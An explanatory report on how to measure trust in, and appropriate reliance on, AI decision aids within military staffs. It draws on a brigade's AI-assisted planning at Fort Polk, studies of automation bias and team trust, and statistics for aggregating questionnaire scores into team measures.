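# Measuring trust in AI decision aids across military teams and headquarters

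## How a headquarters staff uses AI, and what trust and reliance mean

Trust in automation is a field of applied psychology that studies how far people are willing to depend on machines and whether that dependence is justified. Its familiar examples involve one person using one machine, such as a pilot with an autopilot. Military headquarters now use a newer kind of machine, the AI decision aid, which is software that gives staff information, drafts or recommendations but has no authority to decide. Many of these aids run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce new text in response to a request.

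In a headquarters, the person who prompts an AI model is often different from the person who makes the decision. One officer writes the prompt, others edit the output, and a commander may act on it without knowing that AI wrote the first draft. Measuring trust in the tool therefore requires studying the whole group and how it works.

### The staff and its sections

A headquarters consists of a unit's commander and the staff who help the commander plan and direct operations. Armies keep staffs because no commander can absorb everything that bears on a decision, including intelligence that changes by the hour, the state of friendly forces, the ground and the supplies. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes the usual solution, in which each section, or group of officers, handles one part of the problem and passes its judgements upward. The staff's basic product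 is the running estimate, a section's constantly updated assessment of its own field.

A staff section is the part of a headquarters responsible for one function. The US Army numbers its sections, and ARSOF History's *The General Staff System* lists 1 as personnel, 2 as intelligence, 3 as operations and training, 4 as logistics, 5 as civil-military operations and 6 as signals. A letter before the number shows the kind of headquarters, with S for brigades and below, G for divisions and above, and J for headquarters that combine several services. A brigade's intelligence section is the S2, a name also used for the officer who runs it. USIP's *Guide for Participants in Peace, Stability, and Relief Operations* explains that section heads are not commanders but may issue orders in the commander's name with the proper authority. An executive officer coordinates the section heads. In the older Army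 doctrine reproduced in Boise State University's *Staff Positions* (2014), this officer is the commander's principal staff officer, and the heads of the main sections answer to him directly.

### From the division's order to the brigade's order

A brigade has a few thousand soldiers, grouped in battalions, and takes its orders from a division. It cannot simply forward them. The division lays down what the brigade must achieve; the brigade staff has to work out how, and then write an order that its battalions can carry out. The Army's method for this is the military decision-making process. The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, a manual that newer ones have replaced, sets out seven steps, and the Army still uses them:

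1. Receipt of mission: the staff reads the order from above and works out how much time it has.
2. Mission analysis: the staff establishes which tasks the order states or implies, what limits apply, and what the enemy and the ground allow.
3. Course of action development: the staff devises possible plans.
4. Course of action analysis: the staff plays each plan through against an imagined enemy, which soldiers call wargaming.
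5. Course of action comparison: the staff weighs the plans against one another.
6. Course of action approval: the commander chooses.
7. Orders production: the staff writes the chosen plan up as an operations order.

During planning, the staff sends out warning orders, which are advance notices that let the battalions start preparing. Time is scarce, and under the Army's one-third/two-thirds rule a headquarters may use only a third of the available time for its own planning and must leave the rest to the units below it.

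### A brigade at Fort Polk

In April 2026 the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division went to the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where visiting units fight a mock war against a resident opposing force nicknamed Geronimo. Three captains on the brigade staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described the planning in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Their commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, answered reporters' questions about it on 25 June, and *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026) is the transcript.

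The brigade had spent the previous year bringing AI into its planning. The S1, S2, S3 and S4 sections each built their own bot from a large language model, using Army, joint and division doctrine and the brigade's procedures and formats. DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026) quotes Bell as saying he put AI on the staff "where we could control it".

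At receipt of mission, the staff fed the division's order and its supporting documents into an AI tool, which listed stated and implied tasks, constraints, command relationships and deadlines. Officers then interpreted and checked the list. The captains write that the battalions had a complete warning order within one hour, while Bell told reporters "under half an hour". They may have meant different warning orders, but neither figure is backed by a log. Such a wide gap between well-placed witnesses is a reason to time this work from records.

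The staff used a separate tool for mission analysis to extract facts from documents and arrange them in structured drafts. The operations officer took the draft into the mission analysis briefing. People still had to decide which tasks were essential, which assumptions to make and how serious the risks were. The S2 section also ran its bot on more than 25,000 spot reports over ten days in the field. These are short messages about what drones and other sensors had detected.

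The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer devised courses of action by hand at the map. Bell's reason was that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". The captains' reason was that deciding where to mass forces and how much risk to run belongs to the commander and staff, whatever the software can do. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) presented Bell's remark as a finding, but the rotation did not test it, because the brigade did not use AI for this step. War on the Rocks describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base that offers some evidence against Bell's view. An AI system produced courses of action in under a minute and scored 97 percent for viability, while human planners took about 19 minutes and scored 48 percent. But a vendor had cleaned and arranged the data beforehand,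 and the trial lasted only two weeks, so it does not settle whether Bell is right.

The staff used AI again once they had a plan to criticise. The brigade executive officer prompted a tool for awkward questions and put them to the staff at the synchronisation meeting. One example was what would happen to the artillery support if the main attack broke through half an hour early. Bell says time saved elsewhere gave the staff an average of just over four hours for wargaming. The captains do not mention any use of AI to compare plans. The commander still approved the plan, set the commander's intent (the statement of what the operation is for and how it should end) and signed the orders.

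The captains think the most important use of AI is in producing orders. Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer put on a headset and talked through a complex defence for twenty minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. A transcription tool took down every word, and within thirty minutes an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade order in the Army's format. The staff produced three complete orders over the rotation, each in roughly 23 hours.

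The captains report that the drafts contained incorrect unit designations, inverted phase lines (lines on the map that commanders use to control an advance), and invented names for control measures (phase lines and the other lines, points and boundaries that keep units coordinated). March time calculations were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains use the term "hidden confidence" for this combination of errors and polished, correctly formatted prose. Any one of the errors could have caused friendly fire or a missed linkup between units if it had appeared in a published order. The captains say the section chiefs caught the errors because they refused to treat AI output as validated. They recommend that other brigades use version control and name a validator for each class of product.

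This is the participants' own account, and no second brigade planned the same battles without AI for comparison. Practice may explain part of the speed. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, reports that staffs consistently do better at the training centres when they have trained hard on the process beforehand, and this brigade had just spent a year reworking how it planned. The captains list errors but don't count them, and the list can include only errors that somebody noticed. It would not include a wrong march time that got past a section chief and into a battalion's plan.

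### The tools in headquarters by late 2026

The captains do not name their tools, which ran on a connected, unclassified network. By late 2026, the AI service with the widest reach in US headquarters was GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial language models. It offered Google's Gemini first and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, put the number of people with access at 3 million, while ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (2026) reports that 1.7 million people had opened the portal at least once in its first nine months. The new versions of ChatGPT and Grok are cleared for controlled unclassified information (material that is sensitive but not secret), and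 ChatGPT users can build custom versions for their own tasks, much as the brigade's sections did.

Larger headquarters also use the Maven Smart System. DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield* describes how V Corps, an Army headquarters above the division level, uses it for planning and for its common operational picture, the shared display of where everyone is. War on the Rocks describes another tool, Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026 to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what it finds into options for commanders. A Pentagon task force also builds software agents on site with units, including the 101st Airborne. Its leader claims in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* that one agent cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15.

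Two changes in the autumn of 2026 could affect measurements of trust in AI. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was about to replace Anthropic's models across its classified work. An officer who rates "the AI" in August and again in November may therefore be rating two different models with similar interfaces. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the executive branch also has orders to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" for the same technologies. If a questionnaire switches terms between rounds, its results could reflect respondents' reactions to the wording.

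### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is a person's attitude that someone or something will help achieve a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. The wording goes back to the researchers John Lee and Katrina See, and *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) treats it as the classic definition. The paper points out that certainty and control replace trust where nothing is uncertain or nothing is at stake. For example, an officer who can recompute a march time in ten seconds hardly needs to trust the tool that supplied it.

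*Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a study for the Royal United Services Institute in London, counts positive expectations of how an AI system will behave as trust, without requiring a belief in the system's goodwill. The study also sets out the objection that the word "trust" does not fit software, because trust in the ordinary sense includes a belief in the other party's goodwill and present AI systems have no motives, good or bad. Some critics go further and say that engineers should build AI so that people answer for its failures, which would leave no need to trust the machine. The study's definition is the workable one for measurement, since a staff officer can report an expectation without holding any theory of machine motives.

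The objection is still a useful warning, because the people in a headquarters do have motives. A measure of trust has to specify who trusts whom or what. "The staff trusts the AI" might mean that the S3 trusts the intelligence bot, or that the S3 trusts the S2 officer who read the bot's summary before passing it on.

Reliance is a behaviour: a person uses an output in their own work or decision without independently establishing that it is right. Kohn and colleagues distinguish trust from reliance using a model of trust between people in organisations, published by Roger Mayer and colleagues in 1995. Its six components include a judgement of how trustworthy the other party is, the attitude of trust, and the risk a person then takes. Questionnaires can measure the judgement and the attitude, but risk-taking can be observed only in what people do. Kohn and colleagues complain that researchers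 often measure one component and report it as another.

Two invented examples show how trust in a tool can differ from reliance on it. An intelligence officer has used the S2 bot for months and thinks its summaries are excellent, but she checks every grid reference against the original report, as the brigade's procedures require. She trusts the bot but does not rely on it for grid references. A logistics officer thinks the march-time tool is poor, but the order is due in fifteen minutes and he has no time to work out the march times himself, so he pastes in the tool's figures. He relies on a tool that he does not trust. Someone who saw only their questionnaire answers would take her for the heavy user and him for the sceptic, and would not know that the battalions receive grid references she has checked and march times he has not.

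Appropriate reliance means using outputs when they are right and rejecting or correcting them when they are wrong, so more trust or more reliance is not always better. The literature calls relying on automation too much misuse and relying on it too little disuse. A single score can hide the difference. In another invented case, a tool gives two officers the same 20 statements, of which 16 are right and 4 are wrong. One officer uses all 20 and so handles 16 correctly. The other rejects the 4 wrong statements but also rejects 4 right ones, and so also handles 16 correctly. Both score 80 percent, but the first has put four errors into the order, while the second has only wasted some time. Evaluators therefore need to report the rate at which people accept wrong outputs separately from the rate at which they reject right ones. To measure either rate, they must know which outputs were right.

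Nobody kept such a tally at Fort Polk. By the captains' account, the section chiefs handled the draft orders appropriately, at least where they found errors. It is harder to judge how the staff handled the intelligence reports. There were more than 25,000 in ten days, or over a hundred an hour, day and night, and an S2 section probably could not have compared the bot's summaries with the originals at that rate. Whatever its officers thought of the bot, the section very probably relied on it for much of its picture of the enemy.

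Kohn and colleagues limit their review to a single operator supervising automation, which excludes a battalion commander working from the brigade's order. That commander may rely on the tool's march times, received through the plans officer and the section chiefs, without ever having opened the tool. This second-hand reliance can happen without the commander knowing that a machine was involved, so detecting it requires tracing statements back to their source as well as using a questionnaire.

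## Why individual trust scores can mislead, and what to measure at team level

Most research on how soldiers respond to AI studies one person using one screen. It doesn't cover situations like that of a battalion commander who bases a plan on march times from a tool he has never opened. Two recent studies of military samples are still the right place to start, partly because their results show how weakly trust scores and behaviour can be related.

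### What studies of individuals have found

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025 the researchers invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and those who took part earned a small course bonus. In each round, cadets saw an aircraft for a few seconds and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds, five easier and five harder.

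In most rounds, the cadet gave a first answer and then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random. The researchers said it came from either an AI or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. The cadet could then keep the first answer or change it. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

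The researchers looked for automation bias, which here means following a machine's wrong advice, and algorithm aversion, or rejecting its right advice. They counted only the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer by eye. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. The AI was right in many of those rounds. In rounds where it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

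The two groups reported almost the same average trust in AI, 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1. A person's trust score did not significantly predict whether that person would follow wrong advice. This is worrying for anyone who plans to assess a staff only by questionnaire, because the trust questions did not identify the people at risk even when each of them worked alone.

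The gap in behaviour has other possible explanations. In the practice rounds the public got 52 percent right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77 percent. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Ordinary people also had much more contact with AI in the three years between the surveys.

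The figures for algorithm aversion, 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, look doubtful. Kahn and colleagues report 516 easier rounds with AI advice for cadets, close to the roughly 524 expected from 236 cadets with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions. Their total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Because they define following advice as switching, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and changed nothing would apparently count as averse. If so, the figure does not estimate how often people reject good advice.

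Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser came with a record of thorough testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. In a headquarters, most staff learn how good a tool is from colleagues, so what they hear could affect how they use it.

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed a more senior group. They were officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them between 36 and 55 years old. He used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate invented descriptions whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate the effect of each feature. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it from one to five.

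Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. It was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise, and it fell to 0.47 when the description included the highest number of civilian deaths. International regulation raised trust. Neither the type of platform nor which other countries used the technology made a clear difference. When Lushenko repeated one description at the end, officers gave the same answer 87 percent of the time, so they were not answering carelessly.

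The officers in Lushenko's survey rated descriptions of technology, and none of them received an output, checked it or passed it on. A description that includes a count of the dead also fits a weapon better than a tool for drafting orders. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology but measures it with a rating, the kind of mismatch that Kohn and colleagues criticize. He also acknowledges that a survey cannot reproduce the lost sleep and anxiety of a crisis.

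### Relying on a machine through a colleague

Lushenko looks beyond the individual in one passage, where he notes that people sometimes trust AI "by proxy", because they have watched others use it. He expects this to be strong in the armed forces, where leaders set the habits that subordinates follow. In a headquarters, the person whose opinion of the AI others adopt is often also the person who gives them its output.

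In a hypothetical brigade staff of 40 people, five prompt the bots. These five see the uncorrected drafts and rate the AI at 3 out of 7. The other 35 see only what the five have corrected, and they rate it at 6. The staff average is 5.6, which describes neither group. A bigger problem is that the 35 are rating the AI together with the five careful officers who correct its drafts. If those officers are posted elsewhere, the products will get worse, but the rest of the staff will still think highly of the tool for a time.

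No questionnaire can detect second-hand reliance when the receiver does not know that a machine was involved. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to trust when the receiver does know. In the study, 157 people took part in a simulated session with an academic adviser who helped them plan their courses. The adviser made a mistake in some sessions but not in others. Some sessions had no AI, in others the adviser asked an AI to check the plan, and in the rest the AI monitored the session and stepped in by itself. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

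When an adviser made a mistake, participants trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use them again, even though the mistake never reached the final schedule. They held the human adviser responsible throughout. The AI visibly corrected the mistake, but this did not raise trust in the AI. Whether the AI was present, and who had called on it, made no significant difference.

In a headquarters, this could mean that when an S2 officer passes on a bot's error and the commander notices, the commander may think less of the officer but rate the bot the same as before. That is an extrapolation, because in the experiment the errors were the adviser's own. The stakes were also modest, each participant had only one session, and the 157 participants were split across six conditions, leaving about 26 in each, too few to rule out a moderate effect of the AI. Still, Kim and colleagues were right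 to ask separately about the adviser, the AI and the two working together, because a single question about "the AI" would have missed the main result.

### Three reviewers and one error

The captains at Fort Polk credited their section chiefs with catching the errors in AI drafts, and an order that passes through several sections looks well protected. How much protection it has depends on how separate the checks are. Suppose three sections review a draft and each catches 70 percent of the errors. If the reviewers work independently, the chance that an error gets past all of them is

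0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027,

or 2.7 percent. Now suppose that the second and third reviewers see the initials of those before them, assume that the work is done, and catch only 20 percent of what reaches them. The chance becomes

0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.192,

so 19.2 percent of the errors pass, about seven times as many. After the first reviewer, the independent reviewers would have removed 91 percent of the remaining errors. The deferential ones remove 36 percent.

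These catch rates are invented, but the method is general. Each reviewer's miss rate is the share they miss of the errors that every earlier reviewer also missed. Multiplying these rates gives the proportion of errors that get past all the reviewers. A section chief's miss rate when working alone is the wrong number to use here, because it also covers errors that earlier reviewers would have caught.

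Reviewers can all miss the same errors even when no one is deferring. Suppose 70 percent of errors are so plain that every reviewer catches them, and 30 percent are so well hidden that none does. Each reviewer tested alone would catch 70 percent, but the other 30 percent would reach the battalions however many sections signed the order. Well-formatted AI prose may make such shared misses more likely, because it removes the untidiness that makes a reviewer look twice.

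An AI can also miss what the staff miss. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe an exercise on 1 July 2025 in which Army strategists worked out American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor the AI they were using brought up Taiwan, and only the human facilitator noticed the omission. The case shows that adding an AI reviewer does not necessarily add an independent check. One exercise is far too little evidence for Wilcox and Metcalf's broader conclusion that such models cannot reason about the unforeseen.

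Their better-known example comes from a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, during a course for officers who staff the Army's regional headquarters. One team had access to Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network. The team asked it for a plan, which looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The team realised this about thirty minutes into play, but one member still said, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, deference to the machine delayed the necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

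A questionnaire given to that team might have shown one high trust score among several moderate ones, and an unremarkable average. How much harm the one highly trusting member could do depended on that person's standing and on whether anyone challenged them. The remark also gave colleagues a reason to leave the plan alone. A survey of individuals does not measure these interactions. The evidence is thin, though. Wilcox and Metcalf call it anecdotal, and teams also hold on to bad plans made by human planners.

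Controlled experiments on groups are more informative, and in two of them groups were at least as prone to over-reliance as individuals. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone, all using an imperfect automated aid. The crews were as likely as the individuals to miss events that the aid failed to flag, and as likely to follow its directions when other information contradicted them. Training about automation bias reduced the wrong actions but not the missed events. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues, 2023), groups and individuals used an AI model to help predict whether defendants would reoffend. Groups relied on the model more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, although they were more confident when they overruled a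 wrong recommendation.

Neither experiment used a military staff, and in both the group members worked side by side, whereas staff sections often review a document one after another. Together, they are still reason enough not to assume that a second person makes reliance more appropriate, and to measure the effect in each headquarters instead.

### From people to teams and back again

Even a reliable finding about individuals may not hold, or may reverse, when comparing teams. In an invented example, three officers in the intelligence section rate their trust in a bot at 5, 6 and 7 out of 7, and let through 1, 2 and 3 errors respectively. Three officers in the logistics section rate their trust in the same bot at 2, 3 and 4, and let through 5, 6 and 7 errors. Within each section, officers who trust the bot more let through more errors, but the intelligence section trusts it more on average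 and lets through fewer.

Within each section, every extra point of trust goes with one more error, but the section with higher average trust has fewer errors on average. Intelligence averages 6 for trust and 2 errors, while logistics averages 3 for trust and 6 errors. The reason might be that the intelligence section has built a good checking routine, which both removes errors and makes its officers think well of the bot.

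A researcher who saw only the section averages could conclude that trust prevents errors and advise the commander to build more of it. That advice would make things worse, because within both sections the more trusting officers miss more errors. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group data is called the ecological fallacy. The reverse mistake, the atomistic fallacy, would be to infer from these six officers that the more trusting section must miss more errors.

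The West Point results invite the atomistic mistake of inferring how a team will perform from how its members perform individually. Even if cadets are better than other young people at resisting bad advice, a staff of such officers may not produce orders with fewer machine errors. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault would lie with the organisation rather than with any operator's bias. They propose team-based laboratory experiments to test this.

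### What "trust" can refer to in a team

Researchers studying a whole staff therefore have to decide what to measure before they choose a questionnaire. The five main candidates are easiest to tell apart by asking who trusts whom or what.

The familiar kind of trust is each member's trust in the AI. It is specific to the officer, the tool and the task. For example, the same officer may trust a bot to summarise spot reports but not to count enemy vehicles.

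The S3 may trust the S2 more than the S2 trusts the S3, so a full measure of trust between team members requires asking both. This trust may have nothing to do with machines, but it determines how closely the S3 reads whatever the S2 sends.

Trust in the team as a unit is a judgement about the whole staff, so an officer can trust the team while doubting a particular colleague. A logistics officer may think the new S6 is hopeless and still be confident that the headquarters will produce a workable order, because others will make up for his failings.

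Trust in a colleague's AI-assisted work is the attitude closest to second-hand reliance, but standard scales for trust in automation do not measure it. It is trust in a person and a tool in combination. A commander may trust both the S2 and the bot but still doubt a summary that the S2 produced with the bot at three in the morning, when people check less carefully. Another commander may distrust the bot but readily accept its drafts from an officer known for checking them rigorously.

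Trust dispersion is how much a group's members differ in their trust in the same thing. Suppose four officers in one section all rate a bot 4 out of 7, while in another section two rate it 1 and two rate it 7. Both sections average 4, but in the second, what happens to a draft depends on who is on shift. Low dispersion is not necessarily good, since a staff can be unanimous in trusting a bad tool.

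### Two frameworks for trust in the whole team

Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account of these relations in *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams*. They first searched the research published from 2000 to 2021. Of 186 articles, only four dealt with trust in the team in the sense they meant, and two of those were experiments. Both experiments recorded how one person regarded a teammate or the team.

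The framework has three objects of trust: an individual member, a pair of members (a dyad), and the team. Trust in any of them consists of two beliefs. B_m(TW) is member m's belief about how trustworthy the object is, and B_m(TR) is m's belief about the trust relationship with it or within it. Trustworthiness consists of ability, integrity (consistency and sound principles) and benevolence (concern for the good of the team). Because each member holds separate beliefs, two members can disagree about the pair they form.

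Trust in the team consists of every member's beliefs about the team, and trust in the individuals and pairs inside it affects those beliefs. Ulfert and colleagues distinguish a state that the members share ("We trust one another") from what one member thinks ("I trust the team"). Before reporting individual members' views as shared trust, researchers need to use agreement statistics to check whether the members agree.

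The most useful proposition for a headquarters is that team members also form beliefs about pairs they do not belong to, and that these beliefs influence trust in the team. A commander watching the S2 officer work with the bot, for example, is outside that pair. The framework therefore covers trust in a colleague's AI-assisted work, as an outsider's trust in a human-AI pair.

The number of pairs to measure grows quickly with team size. The example team in the framework has two people and two AI agents, which makes six pairs, but a staff of 20 with four AI agents has 276. No one will fill in a questionnaire about all of them, so an evaluator has to pick the pairs that handle the important products.

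The framework also treats the AI as a party that trusts others, in the sense that a program stores and updates a number for how dependable a teammate is. A bot that drafts orders on request usually keeps no such number, so an evaluator can leave out this half of the framework. The propositions are also untested and cover only the early days of a team. Ulfert and colleagues themselves doubt that averaged questionnaires can capture trust in a team, and they call for more measures of behaviour, such as whether members share information.

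*Distributed dynamic team trust in human, artificial intelligence, and robot teaming* (2020), a book chapter, proposes a framework of the same name in which time is central. It starts from the claim that trust between people and trust in machines influence each other, so one person's opinion of an AI affects how much others trust it and how much the people trust one another. A single survey of a single user will therefore miss most of these effects. This is a reason for a headquarters to question several people who have a stake in the same tool, and to do so more than once.

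### Experiments with teams of two and three

In *Would you trust an AI team member?*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) tested some of these ideas on teams made up mostly of students. In the first experiment, 247 pairs, each with a designer and a software developer, designed a fitness app by text chat. Each member held information that the other needed. About half the designers were told that the developer was an AI. In fact it was another participant, who had practised writing like a chatbot. Researchers use this deception, called the Wizard of Oz method, to keep technical faults out of an experiment.

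Designers who believed they were working with an AI found their partner somewhat less trustworthy and therefore trusted the partner less. The effect was small (−0.13 on a five-point scale, 95 percent confidence interval from −0.26 to just below zero). On the part of trust that concerns competence and reliability, partners they believed to be an AI scored 3.95 and human partners scored 4.25. Trust in the team as a whole was 3.80 with a supposed AI partner and 4.00 with a human one, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the teams performed equally well.

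The participants who played the AI also trusted their designer partners less than other developers did, even though they knew those partners were human. Playing a machine, or being treated as one, evidently changed the conversation. That change, rather than any general view of AI, may explain some of the designers' lower trust.

The second experiment used 106 teams of three and added a marketing expert. The developer again played the AI in some teams. This time Georganta and Ulfert found no significant difference in trust in the developer or in the team. In both kinds of team, members who trusted their teammates more also tended to trust the team more. Georganta and Ulfert suggest that organisations might do best to introduce an AI where at least two people already work together.

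That advice goes beyond the evidence. The researchers did not randomly assign people to teams of two or three. They ran two experiments at different times, the second partly at another university, so something other than team size may explain the change. With 106 teams, they could also have missed a small difference. The larger gap for a headquarters is that the "AI" was a teammate with its own expertise and never gave the team a plausible wrong answer to catch. The experiments are about trust and cannot show whether anyone's reliance was appropriate.

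The experiments do show the value of measuring trust in a partner, trust in the team and performance separately. In the first experiment, believing that a partner was an AI lowered trust in that partner without clearly lowering trust in the team, and it left performance unchanged. An evaluator who had measured only one of the three would have reached a different conclusion.

### Matching the measure to the question

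Choosing a measure is easier if the evaluator starts from what the commander wants to know. Some of the commander's questions sound as though they are about trust, but answering them requires a record of behaviour. Two of the measures below require planting known errors, which should be done only in exercises, never in live orders.

| Practical question | What to measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
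| Do the people who use this tool expect it to work? | Each member's trust in the AI | Users rate a named tool and version for a named task; report non-users separately |
| Will one officer act on another's word? | Trust among members | Officers rate named colleagues, in both directions |
| Do officers have confidence in this headquarters? | Trust in the team as a unit | Members rate the staff as a whole; check their agreement before averaging |
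| Will the commander plan on a summary that the S2 wrote with a bot? | Trust in a colleague's AI-assisted work | Receivers rate the officer and the tool in combination, for a particular product |
| Would the night shift treat the same draft differently? | Trust dispersion | Compare the spread of ratings of the same tool, within and between shifts |
| Did the commander use a machine's claim without knowing it? | Second-hand reliance | Trace the claim back through provenance records |
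| Do staff accept wrong outputs or reject right ones? | Appropriate reliance | Compare what staff did with outputs whose correctness the evaluator knows |
| Is a third signature worth the time it takes? | Each reviewer's catch rate for errors that earlier reviewers missed | Plant known errors, and show earlier initials to some reviewers but not others |

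## Turning individual questionnaires into a team score

A questionnaire collects answers from each officer, but commanders usually ask about a section or a whole staff. Averaging the answers describes a team only when its members hold roughly the same view, so the evaluator has to test for agreement first. Before that test, the evaluator has to decide whose attitude each item describes, which tool and task it names, and who answers it.

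### Wording the items and choosing who answers

An item's referent is the person or group whose attitude it describes. In "I trust the tool" the referent is the respondent, and in "our section trusts the tool" it is the section. The two wordings can give very different results. Suppose six logistics officers each rate a tool that estimates march times at 3 out of 7, but each has heard colleagues praise it in meetings and assumes that the section rates it at 6. The "I" wording gives an average of 3 and the "our section" wording an average of 6. Both would pass a test of agreement because the answers to each are unanimous. An evaluator who wants to measure the officers' own trust needs the "I" wording. The "our section" wording measures what each officer thinks is normal in the section, which may have more influence on whether anyone challenges the tool's figures in front of the others.

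An evaluator who changes "I" to "our section" in a published scale has in effect written a new scale. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers the Trust in Automated Systems Scale, warns that changing parts of a validated survey can easily undo its validation. An easy precaution is to try the new wording on a few officers and ask them what they thought the question meant.

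The item should also name the tool and the task. In *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task*, Ficke, Addis and colleagues (2023) asked participants how much they trusted each drone, each ground robot and the team as a whole to do what was expected of them for the rest of the mission. That wording specifies what is being trusted, to do what, and for how long. A headquarters questionnaire might ask how much an officer trusts the version of the S2 bot installed on Monday to summarise tonight's spot reports correctly.

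The questionnaire needs a box for people who have never used the tool. Without one, many of them will choose the middle of the scale, and their answers will look the same as those of an officer who has used the tool for months and finds it mediocre. The evaluator should also record whether each respondent prompts the tool, edits its drafts or only receives finished products, because these groups are judging different things.

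### Five ways to get from members to a team

In 1998, the organisational psychologist David Chan described five "composition models", or ways of relating individual scores to a team property. Choosing one means deciding what the team score represents, and therefore whether members' scores have to agree.

An additive model takes the sum or average of the members' scores, however far apart they are. This is enough for a training officer who wants to know how sceptical a group of 40 people is overall, whether or not they agree.

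A direct consensus model uses items worded with "I" and treats the average as the team's trust only if the members agree. A referent-shift consensus model also requires agreement, but its items describe the group, as in "our section trusts the tool".

In a dispersion model, the team score is the amount of disagreement among members. A staff whose members all rate a decision aid 2 gets the same score as one whose members all rate it 6, because the members within each staff agree.

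A process model describes how something develops at both the individual and team levels. One officer's trust in a bot might fall after a bad summary and recover over a week of good ones. Similarly, a section might add a second check after the error and drop it a week later. No formula converts the officer's pattern into the section's, and a questionnaire given once cannot capture either.

### Testing agreement within one staff

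The usual index of agreement within a single team is r_wg, which Lawrence James, Robert Demaree and Gerrit Wolf introduced in 1984. It compares the variance of the team's answers with the variance that random answers would produce:

r_wg = 1 − s² / σ²

To get s², the evaluator squares each answer's distance from the team average, adds the squares, and divides by the number of members minus one. The other term, σ², is the variance of random answers. If every point on a scale of A points is equally likely, it is

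σ² = (A² − 1) / 12

which for a 7-point scale is (49 − 1) / 12 = 4.

Take two invented staffs of six people who rate the same bot on a 7-point item. Staff A answers 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4. Staff B answers 1, 1, 4, 4, 7, 7. Both average 4. In Staff A nobody differs from the average, so s² is 0 and r_wg is 1. In Staff B the two officers at 1 and the two at 7 are each three points from the average, so the squares add up to 4 × 9 = 36. Then

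s² = 36 / 5 = 7.2

r_wg = 1 − 7.2 / 4 = −0.8

A value of 0 would mean that the answers varied as much as random ones. Staff B's value is negative because its answers vary more than that, which happens when people gather at opposite ends of the scale. Many analysts treat negative values as sampling error and reset them to 0, but in a staff like this one, that would erase the best evidence of a split.

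Staff A's perfect score needs checking too. Six people who all answer 4 may share a considered judgement, or they may have no opinion because none of them has opened the tool.

Missing answers can also hide a split. If the two officers in Staff B who rated the bot 1 had not returned the questionnaire, the remaining answers would be 4, 4, 7 and 7. The average would rise from 4 to 5.5 and r_wg from −0.8 to 0.25. Officers with low ratings may be the ones who don't respond if the staff sees the questionnaire as a test of enthusiasm for AI.

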